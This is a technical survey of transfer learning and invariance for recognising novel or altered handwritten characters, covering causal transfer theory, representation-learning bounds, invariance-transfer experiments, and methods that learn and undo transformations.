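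The cube-root threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that larger circuits adapt slowly. The proof also counts the candidate predictors generously. The logarithm of its count grows roughly as T² log T, which would move the threshold close to the square root of n.

### Experiments with visible steps

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the search on artificial sequences of ten symbols, in which each operation gave a random result 10% of the time. They compared it with a predictor that knew the correct structure and with one that learned from target data alone.

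When the target data included the results of intermediate steps, the search matched the informed predictor after about five target examples. Visible steps make the task much easier because the learner can match them one at a time. When the target had only five inputs and a label, the search needed about 15 examples. In a third condition, the label came from a multiplication that was missing from the source. Here the informed predictor did no better than learning from the target alone, and the search ended up at the same level. Methods that pooled source and target data were one to two nats worse.

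The GCD test used a real algorithm as its target, five rounds of Euclid's algorithm on two digits. The source contained nine arithmetic operations, including maximum, minimum and remainder. From about 20 target examples onwards, the search stayed within 0.02 nats of the informed predictor. After 1,000 examples, learning from the target alone was still 0.13 nats behind and named the correct GCD about 74% of the time, compared with 99% for the search. A neural network version, which avoids trying every combination, performed roughly halfway between the two.

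Another test measured how much wrong causal knowledge increases a predictor's loss. With 100 target examples, a predictor with the correct matching of steps had a loss of about 0.74 nats. When every entry of the matching was wrong, the loss rose to about 2.85 nats, which is worse than guessing uniformly. The search does not take a matching as input, so it was unaffected.

These results support the theory where the learner can see the intermediate steps. In an earlier version of the work from May 2025, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim hid the intermediate values, and all the methods struggled to converge. Images are closer to this case, because a picture of a letter shows pixels but not the strokes, the slant or the clean image before any alteration. Only Omniglot's pen recordings reveal some of these variables.

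Treating the pixels as the observed variables does not solve the problem. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and ε would have to be smaller than one divided by that number.

The theory also assumes there are no hidden common causes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example with two binary variables, X and Y, that share a hidden cause. The mechanism of Y is identical in source and target, but the probability that Y is 1 when X is 1 is 0.06 in the source and 0.34 in the target. In handwriting, a writer's profession might be such a cause, affecting both which characters they write and how they write them.

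### Sharing features instead of mechanisms

Another line of theory, which uses no causal graph, assumes that one set of features computed from the image is good enough for both old and new tasks, and that each task needs only a simple rule applied to those features.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) uses handwritten characters as its introductory example. Distinguishing one character, such as A, from all the others is one task, and the tasks together form an environment. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts would help with every task, so a learner might discover it from some characters and use it for others.

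Baxter's bound on the number of examples per task is of order a + b/t, where t is the number of tasks. Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were known, and b measures how many different feature sets the learner has to consider. If a is 10, b is 10,000 and all constants are 1, a single task needs 10,010 examples. With 964 tasks, one for each character in Omniglot's background set, each task needs about 20, which happens to be the number of drawings Omniglot has of each character.

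Features that work well for the training characters may still work poorly for a new one. Baxter's guarantee for new tasks requires a number of training tasks of order b, which is 10,000 in this example, far more than the 964 training characters. Fewer tasks can be enough in practice. Baxter reports an experiment in which researchers trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

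Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, address a weakness in later bounds of this type. If one assumes only that tasks are random draws from some distribution, there are cases where the error depends on the number of tasks and extra examples of each task do not help. Du and colleagues replace this assumption with conditions on how well the source covers the target. In their simplest case, a linear map turns d pixel values into k features, and each task applies a linear rule to the features. With T source tasks, n₁ examples of each, and n₂ target examples, the excess risk is of order

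dk / (n₁T) + k / n₂

in units of the noise variance and without logarithms. Learning the target task alone gives d/n₂. The saving comes from estimating k numbers from the target data instead of d, while all n₁T source examples help to find the features. This is an average over new tasks, and the bound for one particular task can be up to k times larger.

### An Omniglot-sized source

Omniglot's background set has 964 characters with 20 drawings each, for a total of 19,280 drawings. Shrinking them to MNIST's 28 by 28 pixels makes d equal to 784. Du and colleagues note that their result also holds for a single problem with many classes if the total number of source drawings replaces n₁T. The table gives the resulting values for 10 and 64 features, with all constants set to 1.

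| | Source term | Target term, 20 drawings | Target term, 200 drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 shared features | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 64 shared features | 2.60 | 3.20 | 0.32 |
| No transfer | none | 39.20 | 3.92 |

With 10 features and 200 target drawings, transfer lowers the bound from 3.92 to 0.46. With 64 features, the bound is still 2.92 because there is too little source data to estimate that many features accurately. More target drawings cannot reduce the source term. With more than about 277 target drawings, the bound for learning from scratch is lower than the bound for transfer with 64 features.

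The column for 20 drawings would correspond to a 20-way one-shot task, but the theorem does not cover that case because it requires n₂ to be much larger than k. An n₂ of 20 is not much larger than a k of 10, let alone 64, so the bound applies only to a user with hundreds of labelled drawings.

The version with separate tasks requires many more examples per source task than there are pixels, and at least 2k tasks to learn k features. Omniglot fails the first condition because it has only 20 drawings of each character. MNIST has thousands of examples per digit, but its ten digits limit it to five features.

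The source images must also vary wherever the target images do. For example, the outermost pixels of MNIST digits are almost always blank, so a linear model trained only on digits learns almost nothing about letters with ink at the edge of the frame. The full bound divides the source term by a measure of this coverage, so the term grows without limit as coverage approaches zero.

### Task diversity

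The source tasks also have to use every feature the new task needs. Suppose the features include one for loops and one for crossbars. Loops alone are enough to tell 0 from 1 and 6 from 7, so a learner trained on these tasks could get the crossbar feature completely wrong and lose no accuracy until it had to tell a T from an I.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turn this into a definition that works for many kinds of task. For any candidate set of features, they compare two quantities. One is the extra loss it causes on average over the training tasks, when each task uses its best rule. The other is the extra loss it causes on the worst possible new task. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate,

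worst new loss ≤ average training loss / ν + ε

Here ε is a small allowance, unrelated to the positivity constant. A small ν means features that look good in training can be very bad for a new task.

When the rules are linear, ν depends on how evenly their weights cover the features. Suppose half the training tasks use only loops and half use only crossbars, with weights of 1. Then ν is proportional to 0.5. If 99% use only loops and 1% use only crossbars, ν is proportional to 0.01, and the part of the bound that comes from learning the features is 50 times larger. If no task uses crossbars, ν is zero and there is no guarantee, however many tasks use loops. Adding a few crossbar tasks would help.

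The results of Tripuraneni and colleagues cover logistic regression, a standard classification method, and the error can again fall as the total amount of source data grows. As in the subtraction example, the bound gives a rate but no usable number. One theorem includes a factor of 4,096, so bringing its main term down to 0.1 would require about 1.7 billion source examples per unit of model complexity, even ignoring a logarithm and setting the other constants to 1.

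Their model also assumes that all tasks have the same distribution of images. This fits a user who has a large pool of mixed characters and wants to recognise a different character in that pool, but not one who wants to recognise inverted digits, because inversion changes the images. It may not fit a new script either. Du and colleagues allow the distribution to differ somewhat between tasks in their linear case, but also assume a single distribution when the features are nonlinear.

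### Creating target data from a shared mechanism

Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Few-shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, use a shared causal mechanism to learn more from a few target examples. They study regression, where the label is a number. They assume that an invertible function f turns a set of independent hidden causes into both the inputs and the label. Source and target share f, but each hidden cause may have a different distribution in the target.

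The method has three steps:

1. Estimate f from several source datasets. The researchers train a network to tell which dataset an example came from, in a way that forces it to separate the independent causes. This technique is a form of nonlinear independent component analysis.
2. Apply the inverse of f to each target example to recover its causes, and then recombine the causes in every possible way.
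3. Apply f to the new combinations and train a predictor on the resulting examples.

For example, suppose the input is S₁, the label is S₁ + S₂, and the two target examples are (1, 3) and (4, 5). Their causes are (1, 2) and (4, 1). Swapping the second cause between them gives (1, 1) and (4, 2), which f maps to two new examples, (1, 2) and (4, 6), for a total of four. In general, n examples with D causes give n^D combinations.

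Teshima and colleagues prove that if the estimate of f is exact, the recombined data give the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of a predictor's error. If the estimate of f is inexact, their bound has an additional term that grows with the error in f. Recombining more examples does not remove this term, because all the new examples are generated from the same inexact estimate.

The method was tested on petrol consumption in 18 countries, with each country in turn as the target and six of its data points used for training. With three inputs and one label there are four causes, so six points yield as many as 1,296 combinations. The method had the lowest average error in 10 countries, and in 12 it did better than training on the six points alone. It cut the error by about two thirds for the United States but raised it by about 40% for Ireland. The paper suggests that f may be different in Ireland.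 It presents the experiment as a proof of concept, and the data are very different from handwriting.

For characters, a learner could combine the slant of one drawing of a new letter with the stroke width of another. The theorems do not cover this directly, because a class label is not a continuous number and an image has many more pixels than plausible causes. One-shot learning is a harder problem, because with one example n^D is 1 and there is nothing to recombine. A learner could borrow slants and widths from old characters, but only by also assuming that people write the new letter in the same range of styles. Teshima and colleagues deliberately avoid such assumptions.

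### Whether the causal factorisation adapts faster

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, argued that a model with the correct causal factorisation should need fewer examples to adapt. Suppose a cause and its effect each have ten possible values. The causal model uses 9 free parameters for the distribution of the cause and 90 for the mechanism. If only the distribution of the cause changes, only those 9 parameters have to change, whereas a model that factorises the other way generally has to change all 99. The expected gradient for the causal model's mechanism is also zero, so training on the new data doesn't change the mechanism on average. Bengio and colleagues proposed using this difference in adaptation speed to discover which variable is the cause.

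The argument is based on how many parameters have to change, but the speed of gradient training also depends on how far they have to move. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2020) uses convergence results for gradient methods to justify measuring adaptation speed by the distance between the old and new parameters. By this measure, the causal model adapts faster when the distribution of the cause changes, for both categorical and normally distributed variables. It does not always adapt faster when the mechanism of the effect changes.

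The earlier example with one pixel and the letters A and B shows both cases. The table gives the squared distance when each model stores its probabilities as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Change | Letter first, then pixel | Pixel first, then letter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of As falls from 50% to 36% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Contrast is inverted | 27.0 | 25.8 |

When the letter A becomes rarer, only one number in the causal model has to change. The reverse model needs the same adjustment twice, once for dark pixels and once for light ones, plus an update to the share of dark pixels. When the contrast is inverted, the reverse model needs a slightly smaller adjustment than the causal model, even though the letter causes the pixel.

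The causal model would regain its advantage if it had a separate variable for contrast and had already learned what inversion does, because it would then only need to change the probability of inversion. So modelling letters as causes of images is not enough for faster adaptation to altered characters. The alteration must also be one of the model's variables.

### What each theory assumes

The theories make different assumptions about which part of the process stays fixed, so a result from one may not apply to a problem that fits another.

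| Theory | What source and target share | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* | The distribution of the label given certain inputs | The distribution of those inputs, and the rest of the process |
| Jalaldoust and Bareinboim | Individual mechanisms | Which variables enter them, and how they are combined |
| Baxter; Du and colleagues; Tripuraneni and colleagues | Features computed from the image | The rule that turns features into a label |
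| Teshima and colleagues | The whole function from hidden causes to data | The distribution of each cause |
| Bengio and colleagues | All mechanisms except one or a few | The remaining mechanisms |

A theory of shared mechanisms is the closest match for altered characters, provided the source data include the alteration. The theory of shared features fits novel characters better, provided the training characters use those features and the images are otherwise similar. But its bounds don't depend on causal direction, and would be the same if the image caused the label. The features are computed from the image to predict the label, whereas a writer starts with a character and produces the image.

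Rojas-Carulla (2018) makes the same division in the doctoral thesis *Learning Transferable Representations*. Rojas-Carulla recommends predicting from causal features when the distribution shifts, and training the best possible features on the large original dataset when new classes have few examples. The thesis supports the second recommendation with experiments on photographs but gives no causal argument for it.

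The mathematics therefore only partly supports the causal justification. A known, shared mechanism can remove the need for target labels, but for images someone first has to recover the hidden variables it acts on. The feature bounds do not need those variables, but they require more labelled target examples than there are features. A single drawing of a new letter meets neither condition, so learning from it requires stronger assumptions about what characters look like, such as the known ink probabilities and templates that made one drawing of the letter D informative in the earlier example.

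## Checking whether an ordinary network carries an alteration to other classes

The theories of transfer describe learners that reuse what source and target share, but an ordinary network can label its training images correctly without doing so. For example, it could learn to ignore rotation only for the characters it has seen at many angles. To test whether a network carries an alteration to other classes, researchers train it on some classes under every version of the alteration and on other classes under only a few, then test it on the missing combinations.

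### From large classes to small ones

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used Kuzushiji-49, a set of cursive Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images to make the training set long-tailed, meaning that it had a few large classes and many small ones. The largest class had 4,828 images, the smallest had five, and the whole training set had 7,864. Because some characters are easier to read than others, they repeated this with 30 random assignments of class sizes to characters.

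They then made three versions of the data, each with one alteration:

- In the first, they rotated every image by a random angle.
- In the second, they replaced the black background with a random dark grey.
- In the third, they made the strokes randomly thicker or thinner.

Each image received one random alteration before training and kept it throughout. The largest class therefore contained images at thousands of different angles, and the smallest at only five. The same program altered every class, so a network that had learned rotation as a separate step could have applied it to the small classes too.

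To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the class probabilities that a network gives for an image, p, with those it gives for another altered version of that image, q. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

The sum runs over the classes j, and the result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. With two classes, if rotation changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. The formula does not use the correct label, so a network that gives the same probabilities at every angle gets a perfect score of zero even if its answer is wrong.

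For all three alterations, the average divergence was higher in smaller classes. Zhou and colleagues found this with both a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, and a simpler convolutional network. Small classes also contain fewer people's handwriting, which might have explained the result, so the researchers built further datasets in which every class had five original images and large classes differed only in having more altered versions of those five. The pattern remained, so the main cause was the variety of alterations in each class's training images.

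Resampling, a standard remedy for unequal class sizes, trains the network on images from small classes more often. Zhou and colleagues trained normally for 30 passes through the data and then sampled all classes equally for another 20. This lowered the divergence but left a large gap between big and small classes. Resampling repeats images without altering them, so a class with five rotated images still has only five angles.

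### Generating the missing versions

If someone can write a program for the alteration, they can apply it to the small classes during training, which is called data augmentation. For alterations without a known program, Zhou and colleagues propose generative invariance transfer (GIT), which learns the alteration from the data:

1. Train a generator on the whole dataset. It receives an image and some random numbers and produces another version of the image. It does not receive the class label, which encourages it to learn changes that work for any class.
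2. Draw a batch of training images for the classifier, using resampling so that small classes appear often.
3. Replace about half of the batch with generated versions, keep the labels, and update the classifier.

The user can restrict the third step to classes below a certain size. Generated images are worse than real ones, and the researchers found that generated images can reduce accuracy on large classes, whose real images are already varied.

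The table gives accuracy in percent, with every class counting equally. The last column shows the result of augmenting with the program that originally altered the characters.

| Long-tailed dataset | Resampling | Resampling and GIT | Resampling and true alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background varied | 42.2 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| Characters, stroke thickness varied | 39.5 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
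| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | not available |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 74.3 | 77.3 | not available |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 41.0 | 42.7 | not available |

For stroke thickness, GIT raised accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with the 14.1 that the true alteration would have added. For backgrounds, it gained almost four times as much as the true alteration would have, so most of that gain must come from something else. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator also learned natural variation in the handwriting. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well invariance to backgrounds spread. The divergence is better evidence, and with GIT it fell most for the smallest classes.

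The researchers did not try GIT on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images. GIT did not improve results on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, and they suspect that it needs a more powerful generator there. Newer work uses diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) reports 56.1% on a long-tailed set of bird photographs, compared with 53.6% for an earlier diffusion method. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes several methods that don't use generated images. They measure how features vary within large classes and add similar variation to the features of small ones.

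All of these methods assume that the borrowed variation doesn't change the label. When Zhou and colleagues added randomly mirrored images to the training data for characters and traffic signs, accuracy fell, perhaps because a mirrored character is often no longer the same character.

### One missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, set a task that looks much easier than the one with the smallest Japanese classes, which lacked almost every angle. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the combinations of digit and angle except one. When they left out the upright 5, for example, the networks still saw 5s at the seven other angles and the nine other digits at all eight.

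They tested three architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three did well on new images of the combinations in the training set and much worse on the missing combination. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose improved when they used more closely spaced angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

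With eight evenly spaced angles, the nearest 5s in the training data are tilted by 45 degrees. With 60, they would be tilted by six degrees and look almost the same as an upright 5. A network can then get the missing pose right because it has seen very similar images, without having learned anything general about rotation. If that explains its success, a digit missing a whole quarter-turn of angles should remain difficult however closely the other angles are spaced.

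### Deriving the spectral error

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. Under certain assumptions about the size of the initial weights, training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel measures how similar two images are, and here the architecture determines it before training starts. The prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images.

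Rotating one image of each of two digits to N angles gives 2N images. Images of the first digit have the label +1 and images of the second have −1, and all of them are arranged in a circle so that the labels alternate. The matrix K contains the similarity of every pair of images, which is assumed to depend only on how many places apart the two are on the circle.

Now remove the label of one +1 image. Kernel regression fills it in with the value that minimises yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the list of all 2N labels. The error follows in four steps:

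1. Write the completed list as y = a − εd. Here a contains the true alternating labels, d is 1 for the missing image and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the error.
2. Set the derivative with respect to ε to zero. This gives ε = (dᵀK⁻¹a) / (dᵀK⁻¹d).
3. Because of the circular arrangement, the eigenvectors of K, the lists that K only multiplies by a number, are waves around the circle. The alternating labels form the wave with the highest frequency. If λ_N is its eigenvalue, K⁻¹a = a/λ_N, and the numerator is 1/λ_N.
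4. The denominator is one of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹. These are all equal and add up to the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, so each is the mean inverse eigenvalue.

The result is what Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

ε = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ)

The predicted label is 1 − ε, so the sign is right whenever ε is below 1.

The smallest interesting case has four images, with each digit upright and upside down. The table shows two possible kernels.

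| | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of an image to itself | 2 | 2 |
| Similarity to each image of the other digit | 0.875 | −0.5 |
| Similarity to the same digit upside down | 0.25 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues, from lowest to highest frequency | 4, 1.75, 1.75, 0.5 | 2, 1, 1, 4 |
| Inverse of the last eigenvalue | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mean inverse eigenvalue | 0.848 | 0.688 |
| Spectral error | 2.36 | 0.36 |
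| Predicted label (true label +1) | −1.36 | 0.64 |

Under kernel A, the missing image is more similar to the other digit than to its own digit upside down, and the regression assigns it to the wrong class. Under kernel B, it is more similar to its own digit upside down, and the regression classifies it correctly. Both datasets have the same rotational symmetry, but they differ in which images are similar under the kernel.

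### Class separation and orbit density

Two properties of the data reduce the spectral error. The first is class separation: when the two digits look very different, the kernel gives higher similarities within a digit than between digits, which raises λ_N and lowers the numerator. For the MNIST pairs, Perin and Deny found that λ_N increased roughly in line with the squared distance between the average images of the two orbits.

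The other is orbit density, or how close together the versions of one image are. Extra angles add waves with very small eigenvalues, whose large inverses raise the mean in the denominator. Density also depends on the character. A round 0 changes little when rotated, so its versions are close together even at eight angles, while those of a 1 are far apart.

Real digits do not alternate evenly around a circle, so the researchers averaged the similarities to make K fit the formula. With this approximation, the spectral error closely followed the exact kernel error for pairs of digits. A version for all ten digits, with 13 original images of each, also reproduced the rise in a trained network's accuracy as the number of angles increased. The rise was gradual, without the sudden jump one might expect if the network had learned rotation.

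The formula also shows when the architecture solves the problem. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image. If its last step averages each filter's response over all positions (global average pooling), shifting a digit does not change the output, at least if ink that leaves one edge re-enters at the other. All the shifted versions are then equally similar to each other, some eigenvalues become zero, and the spectral error falls to zero. A convolutional network without this pooling did not generalise well to a missing shift. The pooled network's errors on rotations were low but not zero, and Perin and Deny have no full explanation for this.

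The theory keeps the kernel fixed, but real networks can change their features during training, and the paper does not rule out that some of them learn symmetries this way. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, give an example with arithmetic instead of images. They taught addition modulo 61 to a kernel that updates its features. After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible sums, it answered all the others correctly. But when they withheld only the 61 sums that add a number to itself, it got all of them wrong. Withholding one more sum, chosen at random, raised accuracy on the withheld sums to 98%.

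Swapping the two numbers in every sum leaves the training set unchanged when only the doubles are missing, but the extra gap breaks this symmetry. A learner that can discover a symmetry may therefore fail a test because the missing examples form a regular pattern. Whether this affects rotated digits is unclear, but the possibility is a reason to test several patterns of missing examples.

### Networks that handle new classes

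Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on computer-generated images of objects from ten classes, such as buses, bottles and knives. They varied the objects in one of six ways: position, rotation, size, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then tested the networks on ten new classes, including guitars and sofas.

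In the test, a network received an altered image of a new object and five candidates, one of which was the same object under a different version of the alteration. The researchers chose the candidate whose internal representation was most similar to that of the first image. This choice was right about 90% of the time for every alteration except viewpoint, where accuracy was about 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. As few as 50 training objects, five per class, were enough.

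The invariance was specific to the alteration used in training. Networks trained on rotated objects did no better with shifted ones than networks trained on unaltered objects. The only exceptions were brightness and contrast, where training on one helped with the other.

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, obtained similar results when they applied 18 alterations to photographs of objects pasted onto landscapes. Their sensitivity score is the average distance between the representations of two versions of the same image, divided by the average distance between those of two random images. A score of 0 means complete invariance, and a score near 1 means the alteration changes the representation about as much as switching to another image.

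| Test images | Network trained on the same alteration | Network trained on another alteration | Network trained on no alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Invariance carried over almost completely to new objects but much less to random patterns. A network trained on digits might similarly do better with a new alphabet than with symbols that look nothing like handwriting.

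Speicher and colleagues also froze the networks and trained a new output layer to recognise different objects. Networks that had learned the alterations needed for the new task were much more accurate than those that had learned others. Extra invariances did no harm as long as they did not remove information the new task needed. But in another experiment, the researchers pasted small objects onto photographs and trained a network to ignore them. A new output layer then identified the objects only 15% of the time, compared with 56% for a network originally trained without them.

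However, when Speicher and colleagues tested the networks on new objects, the output layer learned from altered images of those objects. Its accuracy therefore does not show that a network can recognise an altered character after seeing only the normal version. The sensitivity scores are more relevant to that question.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference may be how the researchers tested the networks. Zhou and colleagues, like Perin and Deny, used the label from the network's output layer, while Biscione and Bowers compared internal representations. A network can represent an upright 5 and a tilted 5 similarly and still label one of them wrongly, because the output layer must separate 5s from the other nine digits.

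The training data may shift that boundary in the wrong direction. In the experiment with the missing pose, every upright training image showed one of the nine other digits, so a network could learn that an upright image is never a 5. In causal terms, the alteration M depends on the character Y during training, and the test removes this dependence. Biscione and Bowers altered all their training classes in the same way, and their new classes had no output labels, so their networks could not learn this kind of misleading association.

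The object task was also easier, because it required choosing among five random objects, such as a guitar and a sofa, rather than 49 characters made of similar strokes. This is consistent with the spectral error, which falls when classes are well separated. The object experiments also drew random versions of each alteration, whereas Perin and Deny used eight fixed angles and Zhou and colleagues gave each character image only one version.

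Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) combined features of both experiments in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as model aeroplanes. The networks saw 10 to 40 of the objects from every direction and the rest from only a small range. As in the character experiments, the output layer had to label the partly seen objects in new orientations.

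Accuracy on these new orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, although the total number of training images stayed the same. Transfer can therefore reach the output layer, and seeing more classes under the full alteration helps. The improvement was mainly for flat rotations of familiar views, the only kind of rotation possible for a character on a page. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some units in the network respond to features shared by the fully and partly seen objects, so that invariance learned on one object extends to another.

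These experiments therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Networks often learn representations that are partly invariant for new classes, but they may still mislabel altered examples of classes that lacked the alteration in training. No single experiment has varied the test, the training data and the similarity of the classes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

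### A test for a particular classifier

A practitioner can check whether a particular network carries an alteration to other classes by deliberately leaving some combinations of class and alteration out of the training data. This requires altered images of some classes, or a program that makes them.

1. **Withhold combinations.** Choose several classes and remove their altered images from the training set. Replace them with unaltered ones so that class sizes stay the same. Repeat with other classes, and try both scattered gaps and wide ones, such as a whole quarter-turn.
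2. **Train three networks.** The first sees the alteration only in the remaining classes, the second sees it in no class, and the third sees it in all classes.
3. **Compare their accuracy.** Test all three on altered images of the withheld classes, and call the results A, B and C in the same order. If C is clearly above B, the share of the possible benefit that carried over is (A − B) / (C − B). With accuracies of 50%, 20% and 80%, the share is one half. A negative share suggests that the first network has learned to treat the alteration as a sign of the other classes.
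4. **Measure the representations.** Calculate the sensitivity score of Speicher and colleagues for the first network, once for the withheld classes and once for the others.

If the share is low and the withheld classes have a much higher sensitivity score, the network has not learned a general invariance. The simplest remedy is to apply the alteration to every class during training. If no program exists to apply it, one can train a generator to do so, as in GIT, or use a method that learns the alteration and undoes it, such as the one in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026).

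If the share is low but the sensitivity scores are similarly good for both groups, the output layer is the more likely cause. One can then keep the representations and classify each image by comparing it with stored examples, as Biscione and Bowers did.

A good result applies only to the network in its current state. Biscione and Bowers warn that retraining on new classes can erase learned invariances, and Speicher and colleagues found that the advantage of learning the right invariances shrinks as the whole network trains on more new data. The test should therefore be repeated after each retraining.

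## Recognising altered characters by learning and undoing the alteration

Several methods are designed to represent an alteration as a separate step, which ordinary training does not ensure. They learn the alteration from the available characters, then undo it or allow for it before choosing a label.

### Transformations borrowed from the letter A

Miller, Matsakis and Viola (2000), in *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms*, applied this idea to natural variation in handwriting. They write an image as I = T(L), where L is a latent image, roughly the canonical form, and T is an affine transformation, meaning any mixture of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing. Nobody records T when a person writes a letter, so they estimate it by aligning many images of the same character with each other, a procedure they call congealing:

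1. For each pixel position, calculate the entropy of its values across all the images, then add up the results. A pixel that has ink in half the images has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that has ink in 90% of them has an entropy of 0.47 bits.
2. Shift, rotate, scale or shear each image slightly, and keep the change if the total entropy falls.
3. After each pass, rescale all the images by the same factor so that their average size stays constant. Otherwise the program could lower the entropy by shrinking every character to nothing.
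4. Repeat until the total stops falling.

The inverse of each image's final adjustment is an estimate of its T. Centring a small peak of probability on each estimate gives a density P(T), which describes how common each transformation is.

To classify a new image, the program aligns it with each class in turn and picks the class with the highest value of P(T) × P(L | class). P(T) matters because free alignment can turn one character into another. For example, an 8 squeezed to a tenth of its width looks very much like a 1. Suppose an image of an 8 fits the 1s with probability 0.6 after this squeeze, and fits the 8s with probability 0.2 after mild straightening. Without P(T), the program would choose 1. If the squeeze has a density of 0.0001 and the straightening has a density of 0.1, the products are 0.00006 and 0.02, so the program chooses 8.

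Miller and colleagues then treated the digits as novel characters. They congealed 100 handwritten As, assumed that digits vary in the same way, and chose one clear example of each digit. They applied the transformations from the As to each example to make an artificial training set for that digit. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Real examples per digit | Direct matching | With alignment | With alignment and P(T) |
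|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 96.4 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 60.0 | 89.3 |

*Data Driven Image Models through Continuous Joint Alignment* (Learned-Miller, 2006), a follow-up by the first author, compared the method with a better nearest-neighbour classifier, which reached 48.2% accuracy with the same kind of hand-picked example. With a random example of each digit, the method's accuracy fell to 74.7% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's to 32.6%. Choosing a typical example therefore raised the accuracy of both by about 15 points.

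Besides a shared mechanism, the method assumes that each transformation is equally common for old and new characters, so that P(T) itself carries over. Learned-Miller checked this by congealing ten sets of letters. Each letter's density was closer to those of the other letters than to a simple bell-shaped density centred on "no change". This is useful evidence because the variation came from real writers, not from a program the researchers applied to every class. But the letters and digits came from the same NIST collection, so the test did not include a change of writers or forms. Miller and colleagues also did not report accuracy with a generic penalty on large transformations, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the As.

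### A different range for each image

A single density for all characters is too simple for rotation, because a 0 remains recognisable at any angle, unlike a 6. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a network to predict a separate distribution of transformations for each image. The method draws several transformations from it, applies them to the image, and averages the classifier's predictions.

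The training loss for the distribution is the classification error minus a constant times the distribution's entropy. The entropy term favours a wide range of transformations, and the error term limits that range once the transformations start to produce the wrong character. On a set of only the digits 0, 1, 5, 6 and 9, the network learned rotations through nearly the full circle for 0, 1 and 5, and up to about 90 degrees in either direction for 6 and 9. An earlier method that learns one range for the whole dataset learned a much narrower range for all five digits.

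The part that predicts the transformations does not receive the class label, so what it learns from common classes can carry over to rare ones. Singhal and colleagues used rotated MNIST digits to repeat the divergence test that Zhou and colleagues had run on long-tailed data. The model's predictions changed less under rotation than an ordinary network's, especially for the rare digits.

The same distribution can also be used to straighten an image, by repeatedly moving the image towards the average of the predicted transformations. A network trained only on rotated copies of two cartoon pictures could align MNIST images of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 9, but it turned different copies of a 4, 6 or 7 to different angles. The researchers later found a bug in the code and withdrew a plot that appeared to show that straightening made a photograph classifier more robust. They add that the alignment does not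 work reliably on those photographs.

### Networks that compete to undo alterations

The methods described so far start with a known family of transformations. Parascandolo and colleagues instead train a program to undo alterations using two sets of images, one normal and one altered. No label identifies which alteration an image has undergone or which normal image it came from.

They split the MNIST training set in half and altered every digit in one half. The ten alterations were shifts of four pixels in eight directions, contrast inversion, and random noise. Ten small networks, called experts, each take an image and output a changed version of it. Another network, the discriminator D, scores how much an image looks like a normal digit, from 0 to 1. Training has two stages.

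1. **Identity initialisation.** Train every expert to reproduce its input unchanged, so that all of them start from nearly the same point.
2. **Competition.** Repeat the following steps 2,000 times:
   - Give a batch of 32 altered digits to all the experts, and score every output with D.
   - For each digit, find the expert with the highest score. Update this winner so that its output would score higher, and leave the other experts as they are.
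   - Update D so that it gives high scores to normal digits and low scores to the outputs of all the experts.

If x is a normal image, x′ an altered one and E_j the j-th of N experts, the discriminator's training maximises the average of

log D(x) + (1/N) Σ log(1 − D(E_j(x′)))

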